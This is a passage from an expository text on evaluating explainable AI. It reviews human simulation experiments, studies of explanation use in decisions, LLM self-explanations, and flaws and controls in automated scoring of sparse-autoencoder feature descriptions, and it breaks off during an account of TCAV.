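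Removing the explanations before the test prevents them from leaking the answers. In the version Doshi-Velez and Kim first described, participants see the explanation of the output they have to predict, and many explanations contain that output. A LIME explanation, for example, comes with the probability the model assigns to each class, so a participant can read off the answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine an extreme case in which a heat map encodes only the classifier's answer. Participants would predict every output correctly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

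The four steps describe forward simulation, in which participants predict outputs for new inputs. This tests whether they can extract a general rule from several explanations and remember it. In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of that input. For example, they might learn that the classifier labels a husky in snow "wolf" and have to predict its label for the same husky on grass. The explanation can stay on the screen during the test because it concerns the original picture and does not contain the answer for the edited one. This method tests whether the explanation of one output helps people work out what would change it.

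*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used both kinds of test and was the first to isolate the effect of explanations by including a baseline of unexplained examples. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again.

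Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gives weights to words or features. Anchor finds a short rule, such as the presence of one word, that almost guarantees the model's output. The prototype method shows the stored example that the model considers most similar to the input. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits, the last of which reverses the output. The composite combines all four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. It divides the same answers in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

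| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result, so even these two are modest evidence. The margins of error were around ten points in either direction, and Hase and Bansal warn that other methods may have helped by an amount too small for them to detect. The experiment does show that none of these methods made the models easy to predict.

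One test item shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output. The model rated this review as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as its rule. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and students had to predict whether the rating would change. The rule didn't help because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet". It gave a sufficient condition for a positive rating, but the students needed to know what was necessary. The model rated the edited review as negative, and only 7 of 13 students who had seen one of the explanations predicted this.

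The students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had given its output. These ratings did not predict whether a student would answer correctly. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly improve accuracy. This matters because many evaluations only ask people for ratings, which is much quicker than testing them.

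### Heat maps on three tasks

Colin and colleagues point out that practice could account for part of any improvement in Hase and Bansal's study, because every student made predictions first without explanations and then with them. In their own experiment, Colin and colleagues showed each participant only one kind of explanation or none. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three image tasks, or roughly 30 for each condition.

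Participants went through three sessions. In each, they studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without explanations. They could look back at the earlier examples, because Hase and Bansal's students had complained of having to remember them. The score for an explanation method is

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x)).

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer for picture x, and ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied K examples with explanations. ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied the same examples without explanations. P is the proportion of test pictures on which the prediction matches the classifier's answer. A value above 1 means the explanations helped. The formula does not include the picture's correct label because the aim is to predict the classifier's answer, even when that answer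 is wrong.

For example, after seeing five pictures of huskies and wolves with heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted 77.6% of the classifier's answers. People without explanations predicted 55.7%, so Utility-5 is 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39. After 10 and 15 pictures, the values were 1.29 and 1.34. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve through these points, which is 1.34, about the same as their average.

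Another group saw heat maps that were unrelated to the classifier and marked the parts of the picture that stand out to the eye. This non-informative control addresses the possibility that any heat map makes people pay more attention to the pictures. If so, the control group would improve too.

The three tasks correspond to three reasons for wanting an explanation. The first tests whether people can detect a bias, and repeats the husky experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues with a classifier that relies on the background. The second uses a classifier that separates two plant families by their leaves. The researchers chose families that people cannot tell apart by shape, so participants had to discover what the classifier had learned. The third tests whether people can understand the mistakes of a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The pictures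 show kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confuses. In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the pictures shown.

| Explanation | How the method scores a pixel or region | Husky vs. wolf | Leaves | ImageNet foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-informative control | By how much it stands out to the eye | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | By how much a tiny change to it would alter the output | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
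| Gradient × Input | By the saliency value times the pixel's brightness | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | By adding up its effect as the picture fades in from a blank | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | By averaging saliency over copies with added noise | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | By how far the output falls when a patch covers it | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | By its contribution through a late layer of the network | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

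Bold scores are significantly better than no explanation. Grad-CAM had the highest score on huskies and wolves and the lowest on the foxes, where no method scored above 1.00. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on two tasks. A method's score on one task is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

Scores from different tasks are not on the same scale, however, because the formula divides by the baseline. People without explanations already predicted 70–79% of the leaf classifier's answers, so even a perfect participant would have had a Utility score of only about 1.33, slightly below Grad-CAM's score on the huskies. This ceiling partly explains the lower scores for leaves, but not the result for the foxes, where the baseline was only about 60%.

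Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because the control group scored slightly above 1 on the leaves task. But the control group's results do show that the gains on the husky task did not come merely from showing people a heat map.

Next, they investigated why heat maps had helped on two tasks and failed on the third. They first considered faithfulness, which they measured with a deletion test that blanks out pixels in order of importance and records how far the classifier's score drops. The faithfulness scores did not explain the failure on the foxes or predict which methods people would find useful. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, and some of the methods with the highest faithfulness scores were among the least useful to participants.

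Faithfulness still matters, because a person who learns from a false explanation will make false predictions. The deletion test may be a poor measure of faithfulness, since a partly blanked photograph is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the choice of filler can favour methods that use the same filler internally. Alternatively, a heat map may be faithful but too hard for people to read. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, and six methods and three tasks provide few points for estimating a correlation. It does show that researchers cannot assume that improving a method's deletion score will help people understand the model better.

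The second candidate was complexity, the visual counterpart of counting nodes. Colin and colleagues measured it by how far an image-compression program could shrink each heat map, since simple images compress well. Simpler heat maps were clearly more useful on the husky task, but the results on the leaves were inconclusive, and complexity did not explain the failure on the foxes.

Heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, and this similarity was the best predictor of usefulness. All six methods highlighted very similar regions for the two kinds of fox. A heat map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not which property it used. For the husky classifier the location is enough, because the highlighted area is full of the snow it relies on. If a heat map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether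 the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. With only three tasks, some other difference between the foxes and the rest could explain why usefulness varied. But if similarity is the cause, a more accurate heat map will not help on such tasks, and people need an explanation that names the property the classifier uses.

### From predicting a model to using it

People usually want a model to help them make better decisions, and success in a simulation test does not guarantee that it will. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or saw only its output. The apartments and the model's predictions were the same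 in every case, so any differences between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

As the researchers expected, people who saw the formula with two features predicted the model's output best. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. Seeing the formula also made one kind of mistake harder to spot. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to the US average.

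Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload: people busy with the formula fail to notice that the apartment is unusual. The difference almost disappeared when a note on the screen pointed this out. In another experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. A transparent model can therefore help or hinder people depending on what else is on the screen and when they see the model, and a simulation test would not detect this.

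*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulation task with the decision it was supposed to represent. Participants looked at photographs of 24 plates of food. In the simulation task, they learned how much fat each plate contained and predicted whether an AI system would classify it as above a given threshold. In the real task, they judged the fat content themselves with the system's advice. The researchers designed the system to be wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of plates it had identified as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

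| | Example plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: accuracy in predicting the system | 64% | 64% |
| Simplified task: participants who preferred this form | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: participants who preferred this form | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: accuracy when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A researcher with only the simplified task would have found the two forms equally good for prediction and would have chosen the example plates because people liked them. In the real task, people preferred and trusted the ingredient list. Accuracy was similar with both forms when the system was right, but when it was wrong, people did worse with the list because they were more likely to accept the wrong advice. A designer who relied on people's ratings in the real task would have chosen the less safe explanation.

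Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much attention people pay. People have to study the explanation to predict the system's answer, but they can judge a plate of food after only glancing at the advice. A small follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, which forced them to consider the explanations, and eight of them preferred the example plates, as in the simplified task. The researchers did not measure attention, so the account remains a conjecture. The main comparison was also between different groups of people, and only 65 saw explanations in the real task, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

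Explanations did help in the food experiment. Participants in the real task were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the system's advice, and 74% with advice and explanations. Six years later, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no such gain among their fraud reviewers. The tasks differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that anyone can check a list of ingredients against a photograph, while a fraud analyst has nothing to check a transaction's Shapley value against.

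### Language models that explain their own answers

Most of these experiments concern classifiers and simple formulas. Language models can generate explanations in ordinary sentences, which people can read without training. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help people in a counterfactual simulation. They used GPT-4, a 2023 model, so the results may not hold for newer systems.

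Twenty-eight volunteers read a yes-or-no question that required some background knowledge, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, along with GPT-4's answer. They then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, such as one about a sports car. Next, they read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again. Their instructions were to predict GPT-4's answer regardless of their own beliefs. There were 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups that the researchers had produced in different ways.

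Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the explanations as helping people to predict the model, but a gain of two points in a study of this size could easily be chance. The volunteers also always saw the explanation second, which leaves room for the practice effect that Colin and colleagues criticised. The rise in confidence is much larger, and it resembles what happened with the fraud reviewers, who also became surer of their decisions without making better ones. (Language models that took the volunteers' place gained far more from the explanations than people did.)

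The result also depended on the kind of follow-up. When the researchers added background facts to the question, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When they reversed an assumption in the question, it rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell from 56% to 54% on follow-ups written by GPT-3.5, an older model.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest why. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. For instance, one explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict the model's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. If the follow-up was nearly the same as the original question, people had usually predicted correctly before reading the explanation. If it changed a condition that the explanation did not mention, the explanation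 gave them no basis for a prediction. Sometimes a convincing detail misled them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

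## Replacing human readers with language models

A sparse autoencoder for a language model typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and each one needs a description that has been checked. Researchers can't run human experiments at that scale, so they use language models to simulate human readers, either to predict a classifier's outputs in a simulation test or to score descriptions of internal features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the automated scoring of descriptions a self-referential loop, because language models both write the descriptions and judge them.

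These methods measure understandability only if the simulator's score depends on using the explanation. Several experiments from 2026 show that the simulator can often score well without using it.

### Predicting a classifier's outputs

ConSim, a 2025 test for concept-based explanations, follows much the same steps as a forward simulation test with people:

1. The researchers break a text classifier's activations into directions, treat each direction as a concept, and describe it by the words that activate it most strongly.
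2. The simulator receives a description of the task, 20 texts with the classifier's answers, and a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new texts, with no explanations of those answers.
4. The researchers compare its accuracy with that of the same simulator without the concepts.

The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts. In the original study, concepts from sparse autoencoders and two other methods led to better predictions than no explanation, while concepts from two standard data compression techniques led to worse ones.

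Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, replicated the test with six datasets and four simulators of up to 15 billion parameters. (Poché also led the original study.) The classifiers sorted biographies by occupation, news articles by topic, and reviews and other short texts by sentiment or emotion. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as before. But for three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points, from an average of about 65%. Feature attributions produced a statistically significant gain with only one simulator, and written reasons with none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations than without.

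Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators were mainly solving the classification task themselves. The balanced set of texts should prevent this from paying off, as in tests with people. If c is the share of the classifier's correct answers that the simulator matches, and w is the share of its wrong answers that the simulator matches, then

score = ½c + ½w.

A simulator that always gives the true answer has c = 1 and w = 0, so it scores 0.5. Simulators that received only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Since c cannot exceed 1, a score of 0.7 requires w to be at least 0.4, so these simulators reproduced at least 40% of the errors of a classifier they had no information about. The most likely reason is that the same texts lead both models to the same wrong answer. If a surgeon's biography mostly describes general medical practice, for example,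 both may answer "physician". Balancing the texts penalises a simulator that is always right, but not one that makes the same mistakes as the classifier.

On IMDB film reviews, each simulator given only the task description identified the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but correctly predicted the classifier's output on only about half the reviews.

The content of the explanations also made little difference. In one set of biographies, a sparse autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified, registry". A compression method supplied "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counted against "dentist". The average score on that set was 0.712 with either method. Across all the datasets, the simulators gave the same answer 77–90% of the time whichever type of prompt they received. Explicitly telling them to imitate another classifier,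 even where they would disagree with it, generally lowered their scores.

Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators without explanations did worse. This fits the suspicion that simulators rely on explanations only when they can't easily solve the task. It does not prove that they ignored the explanations on other datasets, because those explanations may have contained little new information. The simulators were also small by 2026 standards and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently.

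### Hidden class names

ConSim includes a version designed to block this shortcut by replacing class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The simulator then has to work out from the examples and explanations how the classifier uses each label.

Poché and colleagues tested this version with a deliberately useless explanation, which gives each class's own name as its only concept. This adds nothing when the names are visible, and it changed the score by just 0.002 compared with no explanation. When the names are hidden, the simulator can learn from it that "Class_0" means "surgeon" and go back to solving the task. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, naming the class beat every real method. It scored 0.022 higher than the sparse autoencoder's concepts and 0.138 higher than no explanation, although it contained no information about how this classifier differs from any other.

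This is a form of leakage, and it probably affects the real methods too. The two margins imply that the sparse autoencoder's concepts scored about 0.12 higher than no explanation. But "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies the hidden class almost as clearly as "dentist" does, so some of that advantage may come from revealing the label. Deleting the class names would not solve the problem, because synonyms and related words also reveal the class.

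### Scoring descriptions of internal features

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to use one language model to describe the neurons of another. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. A simulator then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) in other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

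Researchers soon applied this method to sparse autoencoders. Paulo and colleagues later extended it to millions of features and added two tests that take less compute, detection and fuzzing. In 2025, Puri and colleagues added purity. In all four tests, a language model, often called the scorer, receives the description and some texts.

| Test | What the scorer judges | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
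| Simulation | How active the feature is on each token, from 0 to 10 | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Whether each text fits the description | How well the answers separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in each text fit the description | How well the answers separate correct marks from incorrect ones |
| Purity | How clearly each text expresses the described concept, from 0 to 2 | Whether the texts that activate the feature most are the ones that express the concept |

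The simulation score is usually a pooled correlation, which combines the tokens of all the texts before comparing them:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²].

Here, a is the real activation on a token, p is the predicted activation, ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens, and Σ sums over the tokens. The score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing. Suppose a feature is described as "snow" and the test uses two three-word texts.

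| | fresh | snow | fell | the | dog | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from the description | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction of each text's average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has an average of 2. For the prediction from the description, r = 56/√(56 × 80) = 0.84. The last row assigns the same number to every token in a text, so it shows which text activates the feature but not which token. Its correlation is still 24/√(56 × 24) = 0.65. Recognising the right kind of text therefore raises a pooled correlation, as does finding the right token.

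Detection and fuzzing require yes-or-no answers, which researchers often score by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of positive examples answered "yes" + share of negative examples answered "no").

The positive examples are those that activate the feature or whose marks are correct. With 20 positive and 5 negative examples, a scorer that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + 0) = 0.5. A scorer that accepts 16 of the 20 positives and rejects 4 of the 5 negatives has a balanced accuracy of ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Some researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

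Purity works in the opposite direction, by checking whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly express the concept. Researchers discard the texts that the scorer rated 1 and rank the rest by how strongly they activate the feature. At each text that expresses the concept, they calculate what share of the texts up to and including that one express it. The purity score is the average of these shares. If only the first and third of three texts express the concept, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

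### Whether a feature keeps its score

Researchers often use these scores to compare designs of sparse autoencoder. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its score when they change other parts of the procedure. They used sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one choice at a time:

- the collection of texts, which was either general web text (two collections), Wikipedia or computer code
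- the random draw of ten example texts from the 100 that activated the feature most
- the language model that wrote the description
- the wording of the description, using paraphrases with the same meaning

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the choice changes, while a value near 0 means that a feature's score under one choice is almost useless for predicting its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0, and researchers commonly treat values below 0.5 as poor. In each cell of the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

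| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Redrawing the examples at random made most scores useless for telling features apart. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Similar descriptions therefore don't guarantee stable scores. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed.

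Some of the differences in scores between collections of texts are legitimate, because a feature that detects programming syntax should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between the two collections of general web text. For simulation, the ten best features on one collection overlapped with the ten best on the other less than they would by chance.

These pipeline choices also affected the scores more than the differences that researchers want to measure. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 50% of the variance, the collection of texts for 38%, and the design of the sparse autoencoder for 2%. The design's largest share in any test was 15%, for detection on Apertus. These figures come from the paper's full breakdown; the percentages in its main text differ somewhat but lead to the same conclusion. The exact shares depend on which alternatives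 the researchers included. For example, including computer code increases the variance due to the texts, because code is very unlike ordinary prose.

Some of the instability may be specific to this experiment. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Random differences between features should mostly cancel out in an average over more than 200 of them, so something the features shared, such as the test texts, probably changed with each draw. The paper describes simulation as predicting an activation for every token, but its prompt asks for only one number per text, which leaves few numbers to correlate. Detection had only ten positive and ten negative texts per feature, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05, about the standard deviation of the features' scores within a draw. A low coefficient here partly means that the test was too coarse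 to tell features apart.

Van der Ben and colleagues are mainly concerned with comparisons between papers that use different procedures. A comparison within one paper is safer if it uses the same procedure for both designs and averages over many features. Even then, the result can depend on the test. On Pythia, two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation scores but by only 0.01 in fuzzing scores.

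### Scoring well without the description

A score can be stable without measuring how good the description is, if a cue in the test examples always gives away the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such cues in Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions and scores for sparse autoencoder features.

A stored fuzzing test of a GPT-2 feature has 20 positive and 5 negative examples, each with some tokens marked. In a positive example, the software marks every token on which the feature reaches at least 30% of its highest activation in that example. In a negative example, it marks n random tokens, where n is the average number of tokens per positive example on which the feature is active at all, rounded up. The feature is active on more tokens than reach the 30% threshold, so negative examples have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with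 1.9 in positive examples.

Chen wrote a rule that answers "no" if an example has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise. The rule uses neither the description nor the text. In 1,001 stored tests of 500 features, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had produced the stored scores. For one feature, every negative example had two marks and every positive example had one, so the rule classified all 25 examples correctly.

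This comparison favours the rule, because Chen supplied n and a scorer would not know it. So Chen tried another rule, which answers "yes" if an example has fewer marks than the largest number in that test. On 500 new features, this rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. The newer model Gemma-2-2B had only 27 stored tests, too few to establish a difference. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with a version of the software. That version also reproduced the stored order of the examples.

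Simulation tests have a different cue, which is the token's position. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 examples to 17 tokens around the point of highest activation, so 91% of the positive examples peak on the ninth token, the middle one. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the actual activations. On a subset of these features, this prediction scored 0.72, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.39 using the descriptions.

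The data that OpenAI released with the 2023 method contain the cue shown in the last row of the snow example. For 400 neurons in the data, predicting each text's true average activation for every token in that text gives an average correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. This rule can't be used in practice because it requires the true averages. Giving credit for recognising the right texts can be reasonable, since a good description should help with that. But a pooled correlation of 0.160 does not by itself show any ability to pick out the right tokens within a text.

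A rule's success shows that a cue is available, but a scorer may not use it. To test this, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing examples so that positive and negative ones had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule fell to chance (0.499), but the score from Llama-3.1-70B fell by only 0.001, so that scorer evidently had not relied on the marks. Another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted positive examples 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. This suggests that it used position, although those examples may also have been harder.

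Chen finds that a rule that ignores the description can beat a seemingly high score of 0.84 on the same examples. This finding concerns the level of scores, and Chen does not conclude that published rankings of features or sparse autoencoders are wrong. Chen could recheck only one published difference between two sparse autoencoders, and it barely changed when Chen rebuilt the examples. Another test found no evidence that the position cue changes how features rank, but the test was weak. When Chen deliberately planted a cue in half the features, the test detected no harm in any of 200 attempts.

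### Features of untrained networks

Automated scores can also be high when there is little to explain. Chen cites two studies that show this. Heap and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested sparse autoencoders with random feature directions. In both, the features scored close to those of properly trained systems.

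Descriptions of a random network's features may still be true. A random network turns different words into different activations, so one of its features might be active only on the word "snow", and "the word snow" would be an accurate and understandable description of it. But a high score is then no evidence that the feature reflects anything the network has learned or uses to produce its outputs. Researchers who want to claim that a sparse autoencoder has found a model's learned concepts need scores clearly higher than those from a random network.

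### Simulators of different strength

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that when a language model replaces human readers, the choice of model can determine whether an explanation appears helpful or harmful.

CHIVE is an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model and edits the prompt to find the cause. In 26 of 30 responses explaining a piece of code, for example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers returned by a function called randomNum(max, min). When CHIVE renamed the two inputs a and b, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses. Each experiment provides a question with a known answer, which is whether a particular edit changes the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. Because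 the behaviour is unexpected, a simulator can't answer simply by doing the original task well.

Karvonen and colleagues used the findings of earlier investigations to train two models to explain their own behaviour. They then gave five simulators, which were also language models, the original conversation, with or without the model's explanation, and asked them to predict the effects of new edits. The simulators ranged from Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations the models gave before training did not help any of the simulators. Explanations they gave after training helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate.

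Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the style of the trained explanations, which confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. Strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation alone, so false explanations could reduce their accuracy more. The training would therefore appear to work if tested only with a weak simulator, and to do harm if tested only with a strong one. No simple rule corrects for this difference, because in the ConSim replication the weakest simulator did worse with explanations.

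Karvonen and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the simulator, consult three interpretability tools that translate a model's activations into words, including a sparse autoencoder with feature descriptions. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, and the results were similar with simulators from OpenAI and Google. The tools' output often included both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. A description can therefore predict when a feature is active without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

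If the result depends this much on the simulator, researchers can't assume it applies to people, who gained far less than language models did in Hong and Roth's experiment.

### Controls for automated scores

The most general control is an explanation-free baseline, which is the best score that a simple rule can achieve on the same examples without the explanation. Chen combines it with a shuffled explanation, meaning one that belongs to a different feature. If S is the baseline score, a result counts as evidence about the explanation only if

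score with the real explanation > S, and score with a shuffled explanation ≤ S.

Chen showed that a simulator can meet this standard. The new test used a commercial model called Jev as the simulator and 64-token passages cut at random positions, so the highest activation could fall anywhere. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, compared with 0.194 and 0.019 for Llama-3.1-8B. The best rule based on a fixed position reached 0.015. The descriptions therefore contain usable information, although the stored scores are a poor measure of how much.

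Shuffling would not expose the leakage in ConSim. If the simulator received the name "surgeon" for the wrong hidden label, its score would fall, just as it would after shuffling a good explanation. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend a leakage baseline that reveals only the label. An explanation has to beat this baseline before researchers can credit it with describing the classifier's behaviour.

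They also recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test. If errors make up 80% of the texts, the score becomes 0.2c + 0.8w. A simulator that always gives the true answer then scores 0.2 instead of 0.5, and one that also matches 40% of the errors scores 0.52 instead of 0.7. An explanation that raises w from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.08 to the score instead of 0.05, so the effect of a useful explanation is easier to detect. But the simulator still gets credit for errors it would have made anyway, so the test also needs a baseline without explanations and, ideally, tasks that the simulator can't solve from prior knowledge.

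Van der Ben and colleagues suggest dealing with unstable scores by repeating the evaluation with several random draws and reporting the reliability coefficient along with the average. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators and reporting each one's results.

Kim and colleagues propose bringing people back for part of the work. Their system compares descriptions from three language models and scores from three tests, and treats agreement as a sign that a description is reliable. Because language models may share the same biases, experts also inspect selected features and label what went wrong, such as a description that misses the context or a feature with no coherent pattern. A classifier trained on their labels then sorts the remaining features, so experts need to label only a small number of the 16,384 features in a sparse autoencoder.

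## Measuring how much a concept matters to a prediction

A model's activations can contain a concept that doesn't affect its output. Suppose the last layer of the husky classifier holds two numbers, one that is high when there is snow and another when there is a collar. The classifier calculates its score for "wolf" as three times the snow number plus zero times the collar number. A probe could detect collars perfectly, but putting a collar on the dog would never change the answer.

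Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite evidence that probes can recover information with high accuracy from randomised word representations, and can detect features that a model encodes but does not use. Researchers therefore measure a concept's importance separately, by testing how sensitive the output is to the concept, what happens when they remove it, or whether a list of concepts contains enough information to reproduce the model's accuracy.

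### Sensitivity to a concept

The best-known sensitivity measure is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To measure how much "striped" matters to the class "zebra", researchers take four steps:

1. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one of the original tests, 30 pictures of each concept were enough.
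2. They record the network's activations at one layer for both sets and fit a linear classifier that separates them. The direction v, at right angles to the boundary between the sets, represents the concept.
3. For each zebra picture x, they calculate the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) is the picture's activations, h turns activations into a score for "zebra", and ∇h lists how fast that score changes with each activation. S(x) is therefore the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move towards "striped".
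4. They report the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

The last step discards the size of the effect. The three rows below use made-up derivatives for five pictures.

| Derivatives | TCAV score | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, −0.02 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 1, 2, 1, 3, −2 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 1 |
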